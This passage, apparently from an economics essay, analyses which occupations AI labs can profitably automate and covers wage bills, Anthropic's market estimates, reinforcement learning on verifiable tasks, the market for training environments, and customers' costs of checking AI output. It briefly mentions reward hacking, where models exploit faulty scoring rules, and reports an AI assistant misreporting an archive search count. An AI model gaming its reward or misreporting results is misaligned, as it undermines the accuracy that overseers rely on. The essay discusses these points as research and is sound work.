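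This argument works best for employers with only a few people in a job. A firm with one payroll clerk who loses 80 percent of the work to a machine still needs someone for the remaining 20 percent, and may keep the clerk on full pay. But if a model handles a fifth of the calls at a call centre with 500 representatives, the centre can manage with about 100 fewer people, because the others can share the remaining calls. Large employers can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. The value of automation then depends less on the number of tasks in a job and more on the employer's own wage bill.

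Employers may also pay for automation that cuts no jobs, because they want better work. Imas illustrates this with the O-ring model of Gans and Goldfarb, in which a job's output is the quality of its tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task depends on the time the worker gives it. If a worker splits the day evenly between two tasks and does each at quality q, output is q × q. If a machine takes over one task at quality θ, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and do it at quality 2q. Output is then θ × 2q, which is higher than before whenever θ is more than half of q.

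A machine that does a task half as well as the worker can still raise output. By the same calculation, automating one task in a 20-task job raises output if the machine does it more than about 38 percent as well as the worker. Few real jobs follow this model exactly, and some mistakes are too serious to make up for with extra care on other tasks. But the result gives labs a reason to sell to employers of developers and consultants long before a model can replace either. The profit formula leaves out the value of the better work, which does not depend on the wages saved.

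### Whether higher wages bring automation sooner

In the profit formula, higher pay makes automation more profitable if nothing else changes. Imas writes that firms are much more likely to automate when labour costs rise, and research on earlier technologies supports this for manual and low-paid work.

Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues, in *Induced Automation* (2021), studied machinery patents and found that firms patented more automation technology when wages for low-skilled workers rose in the countries where the firms sold their machines. Grace Lordan and David Neumark, in *People Versus Machines* (2018), found that after increases in the US minimum wage, low-skilled workers held fewer of the jobs that machines could easily do. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more industrial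 robots. Middle-aged workers do much of the manual work in factories, and their labour gets more expensive when they become scarce.

These studies mostly measure the effect of the same kind of labour becoming more expensive, whereas a lab chooses between different kinds of work, so they don't show that AI will reach the best-paid jobs first. Chief executives earn more than payroll clerks, but their pay doesn't make it easier to train a model to do their work, and some of the reasons they earn so much may make it harder. In the patent study, higher wages for high-skilled workers tended to reduce automation, because skilled people were needed to work with the machines. That result may not hold for language models, which can do some of what skilled people do, but it is a reason not to assume that high pay always attracts automation.

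Local wage changes also have little effect on a lab's incentives. A rise in German wages matters to a machine maker that sells mainly to German factories. A lab sells one general model to many industries and countries, so an increase in one state's minimum wage hardly changes the total it could earn. Such an increase is more likely to affect which customers adopt the model than what the lab trains it to do.

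### The market that labs describe to investors

Labs have also used wage bills to describe their prospects. In August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic expected to tell investors that its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured all of the market it could serve (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish*). Companies often publish this figure before going public to show how much they could grow.

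A software company would normally estimate its market by adding up what customers spend on software. The $30 trillion figure is so large because, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, Anthropic instead looked at all the work that AI models could complete, which includes the cost of human labour. For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year.

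Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Parekh reports that the prospectus values the work of the world's knowledge workers in 2025 at more than $40 trillion and describes the company's opportunity as expanding that amount. This differs slightly from the August claim because it allows for AI to add to people's work as well as take over some of it.

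The Bureau of Labor Statistics' pay survey counts 155.5 million American employees with average annual pay of $69,770, for a total wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. That total includes nurses, cooks and roofers, whose work a language model mostly cannot do. The $40 trillion figure is nearly four times as large, so it must count the whole world and probably more than wages.

Under the assumptions used for the four occupations, if models took over 20 percent of the world's knowledge work and labs charged a tenth of the saving, all labs together would have revenue of $800 billion a year, or 2 percent of the $40 trillion. According to Nolan, Anthropic reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, which would be 0.5 percent of the $40 trillion.

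### Why a wage bill is not revenue

Critics of these market claims say that competition will leave labs with much less of the saving than the wage bill suggests. An employer pays a customer service representative $22.40 an hour. Suppose a model can do an hour of the same work for $2 of computing. A lab with no rivals could charge almost $22.40. If a second lab has an equally good model, the two can undercut each other, and the price may fall until it is not much above $2.

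The employer may not keep the saving either. Companies that run call centres compete for clients, and once they all have access to the same cheap model, they will have to lower their prices. Much of the money saved on wages then goes to the clients or those clients' customers instead of becoming revenue for a lab.

Alex Brunicki, an investor whom Nolan interviewed, accepts that the market for a model that does a job from start to finish is essentially the labour market for that job. But he thinks Anthropic's share of that market could come under pressure as companies adopt industry-specific models built on cheaper open-source systems. In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Servaas Storm (2026) goes further and lists growing competition and an emerging price war among the signs that the AI boom is a bubble. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, also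 doubt the valuation Anthropic is seeking, mainly because of its spending commitments.

Anthropic does not yet appear to be in a price war. By Parekh's figures, its direct cost of serving customers fell from $88 to about $14.60 per $100 of revenue between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If competition had forced prices down to running costs, that figure would have stayed close to $100. But the company also spent about $60 of every $100 of revenue on research and development, much of it to stay ahead of rivals, and a lab that stopped spending would probably not keep its prices for long. The critics may therefore still be right about where prices are heading.

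Demand can raise the value of automating a job, because people may buy more of the work when it becomes cheaper. If programming became much cheaper, companies might commission software that nobody would pay for at today's wages, and labs could earn money from work that is not in any current wage bill. Demand for payroll calculations would presumably grow less, since each employee needs only one payslip per pay period.

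Competition also limits what labs can charge for some kinds of work more than others. Many models, including cheap ones that customers can download and run themselves, may be good enough to answer scripted questions about a delivery, but far fewer can find a subtle fault in a large program. If labs could charge 10 percent of the saving on developers' work but only 2 percent on customer service, the customer service revenue in the table would fall from $2.4 billion to about $0.5 billion, less than half the revenue from chief executives' work. A lab with the best model therefore earns most from work that its rivals' models still do badly, and has to keep finding more of that work as they catch up.

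## Why work with checkable results is easier to train for

A lab can direct training at a kind of work only if it can score attempts at that work. Payroll calculations are easy to score, while a chief executive's acquisitions may take years to judge. In the profit formula, this difference affects F, the fixed cost of preparing a model for an occupation, so a lab could expect very different profits from automating two occupations with the same wage bill.

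### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a lab wants a model to learn payroll work. It first needs a training environment, which is a simulated workplace or task, with a scoring rule, in which a model practises. Here the environment might be a copy of some payroll software, filled with an invented company's time sheets, plus a file of correct answers that the model can't see. One round of training then has four steps:

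1. The model receives a task, such as working out March pay for 40 employees.
2. It attempts the task many times, perhaps 64. The attempts differ because a model picks its words and actions partly at random.
3. A program compares each result with the answer file and awards 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else.
4. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely.

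The lab repeats this with thousands of other tasks. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward because a program can award it by a fixed rule. For programming, the environment is often a folder of code with a known fault, and the score depends on whether a set of tests passes after the model edits the code.

The fourth step compares attempts. In a simple version, each attempt is weighted by its score minus the group's average score. If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

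Labs therefore want tasks that are hard but not impossible. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and at companies that build training environments. Several wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a lab might discard a task once the model gets it right about 70 percent of the time.

A lab can train a model to do payroll without showing it how, as long as the lab can cheaply and repeatedly tell good results from bad ones. The model can also find methods that no clerk uses, so it may become better than the best human workers.

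### Slow, noisy and contested scores

Training a model on 10,000 tasks, with 64 attempts at each, requires 640,000 scores. A program can produce them while training runs, but people are much slower and more expensive. According to *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026), platforms recruit specialised professionals for $100 an hour or more. If professionals paid $100 an hour spent 15 minutes scoring each attempt, the scores would cost $16 million, and the lab would have to pay again the next time it trained a model on those tasks.

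Hiring more people doesn't help when the outcome itself takes time to appear. For example, a lab can't carry out 64 versions of an acquisition and wait to see which ones made money.

Scores can also be wrong. Even a low error rate does a lot of damage when success is rare. Suppose 5 percent of a model's attempts are right, and the scoring program passes all of those but also passes 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 50 good ones and about 48 bad ones, so nearly half of what the model learns to repeat is bad.

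Scoring can go wrong even in programming, where it is supposed to be easy. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known test of whether models can fix bugs in real software. Huang and Wang (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, report that OpenAI stopped using it and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Many training tasks for programming have the same design. Models can also learn to exploit a faulty scoring rule, which is called reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently put resistance to reward hacking first when judging the quality of a task.

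Some work has no agreed score. Two partners in a law firm may read two memos carefully and still disagree about which is better. If the lab trains on both partners' ratings, the ratings will sometimes push the model in opposite directions, and if it trains on only one partner's, the model learns that partner's taste.

Long tasks are also harder to train for. A model may take 300 steps to prepare a set of accounts and get one score at the end. If one wrong step brings that score to zero, training makes the 299 good steps less likely too, because the score doesn't show which step was wrong. Scoring the steps separately would help, but then someone has to decide what each step should look like.

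### Wei's claim about verification

Jason Wei, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, generalized these observations in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei claims that the ease of training AI for a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is" and expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Checking a piece of work can take less effort than doing it, about the same, or far more. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

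Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Many tests give only a pass or a fail, so they lack the last property. Wei notes that averaging the results of many such tests gives a more graded score.

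The main evidence that ease of training is proportional to how verifiable a task is comes from benchmarks. AI has solved most of those researchers have proposed, and nearly all of them are easy to verify. This evidence is limited because, as Wei points out, researchers rarely adopt a benchmark that is hard to score, which leaves few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. "Proportional" is also not meant literally, since nobody has a unit for how verifiable a task is. The mechanism is still sound, because a fast, accurate score allows more practice and makes more of that practice useful.

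Karpathy makes a similar argument by comparing AI with older software, which could do only tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. He argues that the best predictor of whether AI can automate a task is now whether the results can be checked, because a model can practise any task that people can score.

A lab can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. Checking a payroll by hand takes about as long as preparing it, but employers have years of finished payrolls on file, which a lab can use as an answer key. Wei gives the similar example of programming exercises, where reading someone's code is tedious but a good set of tests can check it almost at once.

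### Which occupations suit this kind of training

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, by Philip Moreira Tomei and Bouke Klein Teeselink, applies this reasoning to every occupation in the US economy. It uses a language model to rate 17,951 O*NET tasks from 894 occupations by how feasible it would be to build an environment in which a model could learn each task.

The rating first excludes tasks that require a lot of physical interaction with the world, because the environments exist only in software. These tasks, 43.9 percent of the total, get a score of zero. The model then rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

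| Dimension | A task scores high if | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | a program can check the result by a fixed rule | 5.2 |
| Simulation | a lab can cheaply copy the setting in software | 5.6 |
| Observability | all the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | one instance of the task is much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
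| Feedback | signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | software can do it without clicking through screens | 6.6 |
| Output | it leaves a finished product that someone can grade | 6.6 |

The RL Feasibility Index, where RL stands for reinforcement learning, puts the average of the eight ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (mean score − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with a mean score of 8 gets (8 − 1) / 9 × 100 = 77.8. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

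Clerical occupations score highest. Data entry keyers score 76.1, proofreaders 75.5, payroll clerks 75.2 and order clerks 74.3. Statistical assistants, travel agents, tax preparers, credit clerks, insurance claims clerks and data warehousing specialists all score above 70. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons, housekeeping cleaners and floor sanders, score zero because none of their tasks pass the physical gate. Among occupational groups, computer and mathematical work, which includes software development, has the highest average score at 56.1. Office and administrative work is next at 53.2, and construction is last at 7.6.

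Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared these scores with pay by linking them to 94.5 million US job records from November 2025. The average score rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to a peak of 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. The average is also highest for jobs of middle seniority, at about 43, compared with 37.0 for entry-level jobs and 34.2 for executives. After accounting for seniority, they found no clear link between an occupation's score and its average salary.

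A lab therefore can't assume that well-paid work is either easy or hard to train for. Payroll clerks have the third-highest score of all 894 occupations but the smallest wage bill of the four examples. Chief executives have six times the wage bill of payroll clerks but score low because their results can be disputed and their surroundings are hard to simulate. Of the four, only software development appears to have both a high score and a large wage bill.

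The index's correlation with the beta score of Eloundou and colleagues is 0.912 across all tasks, but only 0.379 among tasks that pass the physical gate. Among those same tasks, its correlation with the version of beta based on human ratings is −0.102. The two indices often disagree about office and creative work. A model saves writers and physicists a lot of time, but their work is hard to score. Power plant operators write little, so a model saves them little time, but their instruments show immediately whether a decision was right.

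Models did all the rating, which is a reason for caution given the disagreements Yin and colleagues found. These ratings were more consistent, with correlations between 0.965 and 0.971 among three models' occupation scores. Some of that agreement must come from the physical gate, since physical jobs such as dishwashing are easy to agree on, and the models may share biases. Nobody has yet compared the index with what labs train for or what employers automate. The models were also told to consider methods that might plausibly exist within five years, so the index is partly a forecast.

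Giving all eight dimensions the same weight is also debatable. A task that scored 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would get 87.5, higher than any occupation on the list, even though, by Wei's argument, a lab could hardly train for it. Such tasks are probably rare, because verification scores correlate positively with most of the others.

### How use produces more training data

The index describes each task at one moment, but a task can become easier to train for once machines start doing it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model of this process. In the model, each time a person or machine performs a task, the work produces data. The data makes machines better at the task, so firms use them for more of it, which produces more data.

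In the simplest version, the data available for a task is the starting amount plus one unit for every unit of the task done since. A machine's productivity at the task is

productivity = f × D^η

where D is the amount of data and η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data becomes less useful. With η at 0.5, it takes four times the data to double productivity. The factor f differs between tasks. One way to read it is as the speed at which a task generates useful data, and Farboodi and colleagues suggest that this speed is higher for tasks that are easy to verify.

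A high f gives a task a lasting advantage. If η = 0.5 and the economy can moderately substitute one task for another, a task with twice the f of another will have four times as much data in the long run, and machines will be four times as productive at it. Easy verification makes each unit of data more useful, and it also leads to machines being used more for the task, which produces more data.

Whether machines eventually do everything depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is at or below 1/η, demand for the tasks that machines do badly stays strong enough that machines eventually take those over too, and wages rise at first and then stagnate. If it is above 1/η, investment keeps going to the tasks that already have the most data, people keep doing the rest, and wages continue to grow. Even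 where full automation is the eventual outcome, the last tasks take a long time to automate, because computing power earns more on tasks with plenty of data than on the ones people still do.

Data from one task may also help with another. A model that practises programming might get better at general reasoning, which would give labs a reason to train on programming beyond what programmers are paid. Farboodi and colleagues show that if every task is linked to every other through some chain of such spillovers, full automation follows in the long run whatever the elasticity. Automation can still be very uneven along the way, with a core of closely related tasks automated early and the rest later, as data reaches them. How well skills transfer in practice is an open question. One person who spoke to Barber and Denain said mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other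 abilities.

The loop can't start until a machine can do the task at all. Farboodi and colleagues call this a "cold start" problem and model it by treating a machine as useless until it has (C/f)^(1/η) units of data, where C is a hurdle specific to the task. With C at 10 and η at 0.5, a task with f = 1 needs 100 units and a task with f = 2 needs 25. Labs get past this hurdle by paying lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce data.

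The model assumes that data from the machines' use reaches whoever trains them. If an employer refuses to share its records, the feedback loop slows or stops. Labs have responded by buying data they cannot collect themselves.

### The market for practice tasks and expert data

Labs build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist companies. Barber and Denain reported that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complicated product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, can cost around $300,000, though a lab can use it for many tasks.

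The computing used to train on a task often costs more than the task itself. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, gives an example in which a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. The computing costs $480 each time a lab trains on the task, or $2,400 if the lab uses it five times. Saving $1,000 on a badly written task makes little sense if training on it then wastes $2,400 in computing.

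At these prices, preparing a model for an occupation could cost less than the $500 million in the earlier profit table. Writing 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each and running them at $2,400 each would cost $44 million. That excludes integration with customers' systems, which may well cost more, but training for payroll work looks affordable.

Mercor, one of the largest companies in this market, recruits professionals to write tasks, set scoring rules and judge answers. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company has a network of more than 5 million experts and that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $2 billion in June 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million. About 91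 percent of that came from companies that develop AI models, so they paid Mercor roughly $560 million in six months. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts.

In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications for models to practise in. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes a model working in a simulated spreadsheet or a queue of sales records, getting the task wrong and trying again. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that a model can learn almost any task that someone can clearly define and score, and that places to practise are now in short supply. His company sells those places, so this is partly a sales pitch, but others are investing on the same theory. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on another startup that builds simulated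 jobs, with the head of Microsoft AI among its investors.

Other companies sell to labs in China as well as the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, though this figure covers more than training environments. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI, a rival of Mercor, sold environments to two of those labs and that these environments greatly improved the labs' models.

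The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. That is small compared with its spending on computing and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At current prices, the cost of tasks is unlikely to limit a large lab. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the harder problem was producing more tasks without lowering their quality, because someone has to manage the experts and check their work.

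Labs also want recordings of people at work. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a Reuters report that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents. They also cite a report that OpenAI expects the whole economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine" that learns from recordings of professionals' daily work. Huang and Wang report prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work.

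A recording shows what an employee did but not whether they did it well, so it is most useful as an example for a model to imitate. Barber and Denain note that imitation is the more practical method when good examples are easy to get and a reliable score is not. Recordings could therefore help labs most with work that is hard to verify, although a model that only imitates has no obvious way to surpass the people it copies.

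Employers' own rules are harder to buy. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. A customer service model can learn how to handle refunds in a simulated call centre, but the retailer's policy determines whether a refund was right.

### Buying a score for law, medicine or writing

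A lab can make professional work easier to check by paying an expert to write a rubric, which is a list of specific things a good answer should contain. Another model, which researchers call an AI judge, then marks each attempt against the rubric. This lets labs train models on much professional work that they would otherwise have to leave alone.

Suppose the task is to write a memo on whether a supplier has broken a contract. A lawyer might set 3 points for finding the right clause, 2 for correctly stating the deadline for a claim, 3 for citing only real cases and 2 for making a clear recommendation. The judge reads each memo and adds up the points it earns. A memo that gets everything right except the deadline scores 8 out of 10.

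Scoring attempts with a rubric is much cheaper than asking lawyers to read every one. If a lawyer takes four hours to write the rubric at $100 an hour, it costs $400. A lab that makes 64 attempts in each of five training runs uses the rubric 320 times, so the lawyer's time costs $1.25 per score, compared with $25 if a lawyer spends 15 minutes reading each attempt. The $1.25 doesn't include the cost of running the judge model.

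A rubric gives a task some, but not all, of the properties on Wei's list. With one, a lab can score attempts quickly, score many at once, and rank them. Experts may still disagree about what belongs in the rubric. The judge can also misread an answer, or give points to a memo that mentions every item in the rubric but argues badly. Even programming partly needs this kind of judgement. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some are better designed than others.

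Training on work that is hard to check has produced modest gains so far. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training on open-ended tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations that produce work no simple program can check, such as litigation chronologies. The company tailored a scoring rule to each task. The trained model outscored the model it started from on all six benchmarks of office work, by an average of 4.1 points.

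On the company's own set of tasks, the trained model scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5. It cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Fable 5 and $6.96 for Opus 5.5. The starting model was already strong and cheap, so the training explains only part of these results. Still, a small company was able to do this, which suggests that scores for professional work are now attainable.

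Mercor got a larger gain from 1,928 tasks that specialists prepared. According to EconoTimes, training on them raised an openly available Chinese model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. At the usual prices, the 1,928 training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million.

Better scores on set tasks don't guarantee work that an employer would accept. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Consistent with this, Tomei and Klein Teeselink's model gave verification the second-lowest average rating of the eight dimensions, even though its instructions were to allow for rubrics and AI judges.

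Some evidence suggests that money influences which work gets scored. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts the occupations for which public benchmarks include scored tasks. Benchmarks cover 5 of 7 legal occupations and 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics, but only 21 of 51 in office and administrative work, even though the RL Feasibility Index ranks that work as much easier to train for than most. High pay in law and computing may explain the difference. However, the map leaves out benchmarks that models have already mastered, so some clerical work may be missing because it was easy for models. Coverage is lower still in arts and media (13 of 40) and among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89), many of whom do physical work.

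Whether work can be checked therefore depends partly on how much a lab spends, and high total wages for that work can justify the spending. But a rubric can't replace an outcome that nobody has seen yet. Experienced directors could write a rubric for memos that recommend acquisitions, and a model could learn to produce memos they would approve of. It would still take years to find out whether the companies were worth buying.

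## What it costs the customer to check the output

Unlike a lab training a model, a customer who receives a finished memo or program usually has no answer key, so someone has to check whether the work is good enough to use. The time this takes often costs more than the AI does.

### When handing over a task pays

Handing a task to AI saves an employer money if

p + v + q × r + m × h < c

- **p** is the price of the AI's attempt.
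- **v** is the cost of checking the output.
- **q** is the share of attempts that fail the check, and **r** is the cost of redoing one.
- **m** is the chance that an error gets past the check, and **h** is the harm it then does.
- **c** is what it would cost to have a worker do the task.

Suppose a task takes a worker two hours at $60 an hour, so c is $120. The AI costs $3 and checking its output costs $20. One attempt in five fails, and the worker then does the task from scratch, which adds 0.2 × $120 = $24 on average. If missed errors do no harm, delegating the task costs $3 + $20 + $24 = $47, and the employer saves $73.

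If the output is so hard to check that checking costs $105, the total rises to $132 and the employer should keep the worker. The employer should also keep the worker if checking still costs $20 but there is a 1 percent chance of missing an error that does $10,000 of damage, because that risk adds an expected $100 and brings the total to $147.

The price of the AI hardly matters in this example. Making the AI free would save $3, while halving the checking cost would save $10 and halving the failure rate would save $12.

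People make mistakes too, so m should include only the errors AI adds to those the worker would have made. If the worker would have let the $10,000 error through just as often, it doesn't affect the choice between them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* also adds a cost for risk to both sides. The risks of using people include mistakes, absence and staff turnover, while those of using AI are unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to the firm's reputation. In the paper's basic model, the whole task goes to whichever side is cheaper, so a small fall in the cost of checking can shift all of it to AI at once.

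### How much checking is worth doing

An employer can choose how carefully to check. More checking raises v but lowers m. To model this choice, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before.

In this model, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

threshold = κ / (C − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R is the time to repair it, and C is the time it costs someone later if nobody catches it. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and C at 10 hours, the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85 percent. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate / threshold). That comes to about 12 minutes per draft if 10 percent of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if 1 percent do.

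It follows that a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, at least until the model is good enough that nobody needs to check it. As the error rate falls, a sensible checker spends less time looking, so about 0.85 percent of drafts still go out with an error. The exact result depends on how quickly checkers find errors, and Lijo shows that it doesn't hold under some other assumptions. But it's a reason to doubt that better models will automatically reduce mistakes in the finished work.

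Customers also don't know the error rate on their own tasks. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent, an employer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

An employer who trusts the AI too much will save time and let more errors through. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 draft financial briefs against company filings. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the model the true error rate, none of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. When the stated rate was 3 percent, the model looked nothing up for 29 of the drafts, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. Based on the values in the model's instructions, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of expected harm.

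Lijo reanalyzes an experiment in which management consultants did a task that the designers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5 percent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Using AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

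### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. They give every task two costs:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the first formula, H is the complexity of the task, K is the amount of computing, A is public knowledge, and P is private knowledge such as a firm's own records. In the second, w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is how long it takes to find out whether the output is right. This t ranges from a fraction of a second for a programming error that a compiler catches to years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost, even if reading the output took only an hour, because the checker remains responsible for the result.

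Doubling the amount of computing halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the output by hand. Hiring a more experienced checker may not lower that cost either. If someone with twice the experience checks the work in half the time but earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

The measurability gap compares two shares of all tasks:

Δm = m_A − m_H

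Here m_A is the share of tasks that cost less to automate than a worker's wage, and m_H is the share that cost less to verify than B, the most anyone is willing to pay for verification. Catalini and colleagues place tasks that pass both tests in the Safe Industrial Zone, and tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in the Runaway Risk Zone.

The gap can differ from the size of the Runaway Risk Zone, which is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Suppose that out of ten tasks, six are cheap to automate, seven are cheap to verify, and four are both. The gap is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, but two of the ten tasks are in the zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the danger comes from tasks in the zone.

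They predict that firms will use AI for such tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. The delegation rule gives the same result. If 90 percent of the harm from the $10,000 error falls on someone else, the firm counts only a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $10. Delegation then seems to cost $57, although the full cost is still $147, so the firm delegates the task. Legal liability would change this by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

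### Which assumptions the prediction needs

Part of the prediction follows from how the model is set up. The model includes computing in its formula for automation but not in its formula for human verification, so more computing must eventually make every task cheap to automate without changing the cost of human checking. The core model also takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given. Catalini and colleagues point out that if a few expensive failures persuaded firms to spend more on checking, B would rise and the gap would shrink.

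Under the model's assumptions, experience also declines as AI takes over routine work, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it. In the simplest version, the long-run level of experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, so halving that time eventually halves experience and doubles the cost of verification. The paper proposes simulated practice as a remedy, so the outcome depends on whether anyone pays for it.

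I think the most important assumption is that AI can't reliably check AI, because otherwise verification would get cheaper along with automation. Catalini and colleagues argue that a model and its checker will share blind spots. They represent this with a large penalty, whose size they assume rather than estimate.

In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an AI assistant reported that an archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, when 4,772 matched the search. AI verifiers rejected this answer when the search results included a notice that thousands more documents matched, but without the notice they made the same mistake as the assistant. A person who saw only the results without the notice might well have made it too. An employer could fix this problem by giving the verifier its own access to the archive, so that it doesn't rely on the same incomplete information as the assistant.

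Lijo's reviewer did better. It missed some wrong figures, but only because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did, it corrected the figure, even though the drafts also came from a Claude model. However, Lijo had planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both models naturally make the same mistake.

### How long people spend checking

Several studies have measured checking time, but they define it differently. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. When experienced programmers were allowed to use AI, they spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They took 19 percent longer than without AI but believed afterwards that it had made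 them 20 percent faster. The models are long out of date, but the misjudgement suggests that customers may not know how much time checking takes.

Another study, cited in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), found that 21 programmers spent 22.4 percent of their sessions thinking about and verifying an assistant's suggestions. For longer tasks, Lijo cites figures from OpenAI's GDPval test, where experts needed 109 minutes to review an output and 404 minutes to do the task themselves. An employer who reviews every output that carefully can get the work done at most about 3.7 times as fast, even if the model responds instantly and is never wrong.

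Surveys of office workers suggest that checking and fixing AI output takes up a large part of the time AI saves. In a survey of 3,200 employees by Workday, a business software company, 85 percent said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, Quartz reports. Workday estimated that they lost about 37 percent of the saved time to correcting and rewriting AI output. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports on another survey, in which workers said they saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. These figures rest on workers' own estimates, which can be very wrong, as they were for METR's programmers.

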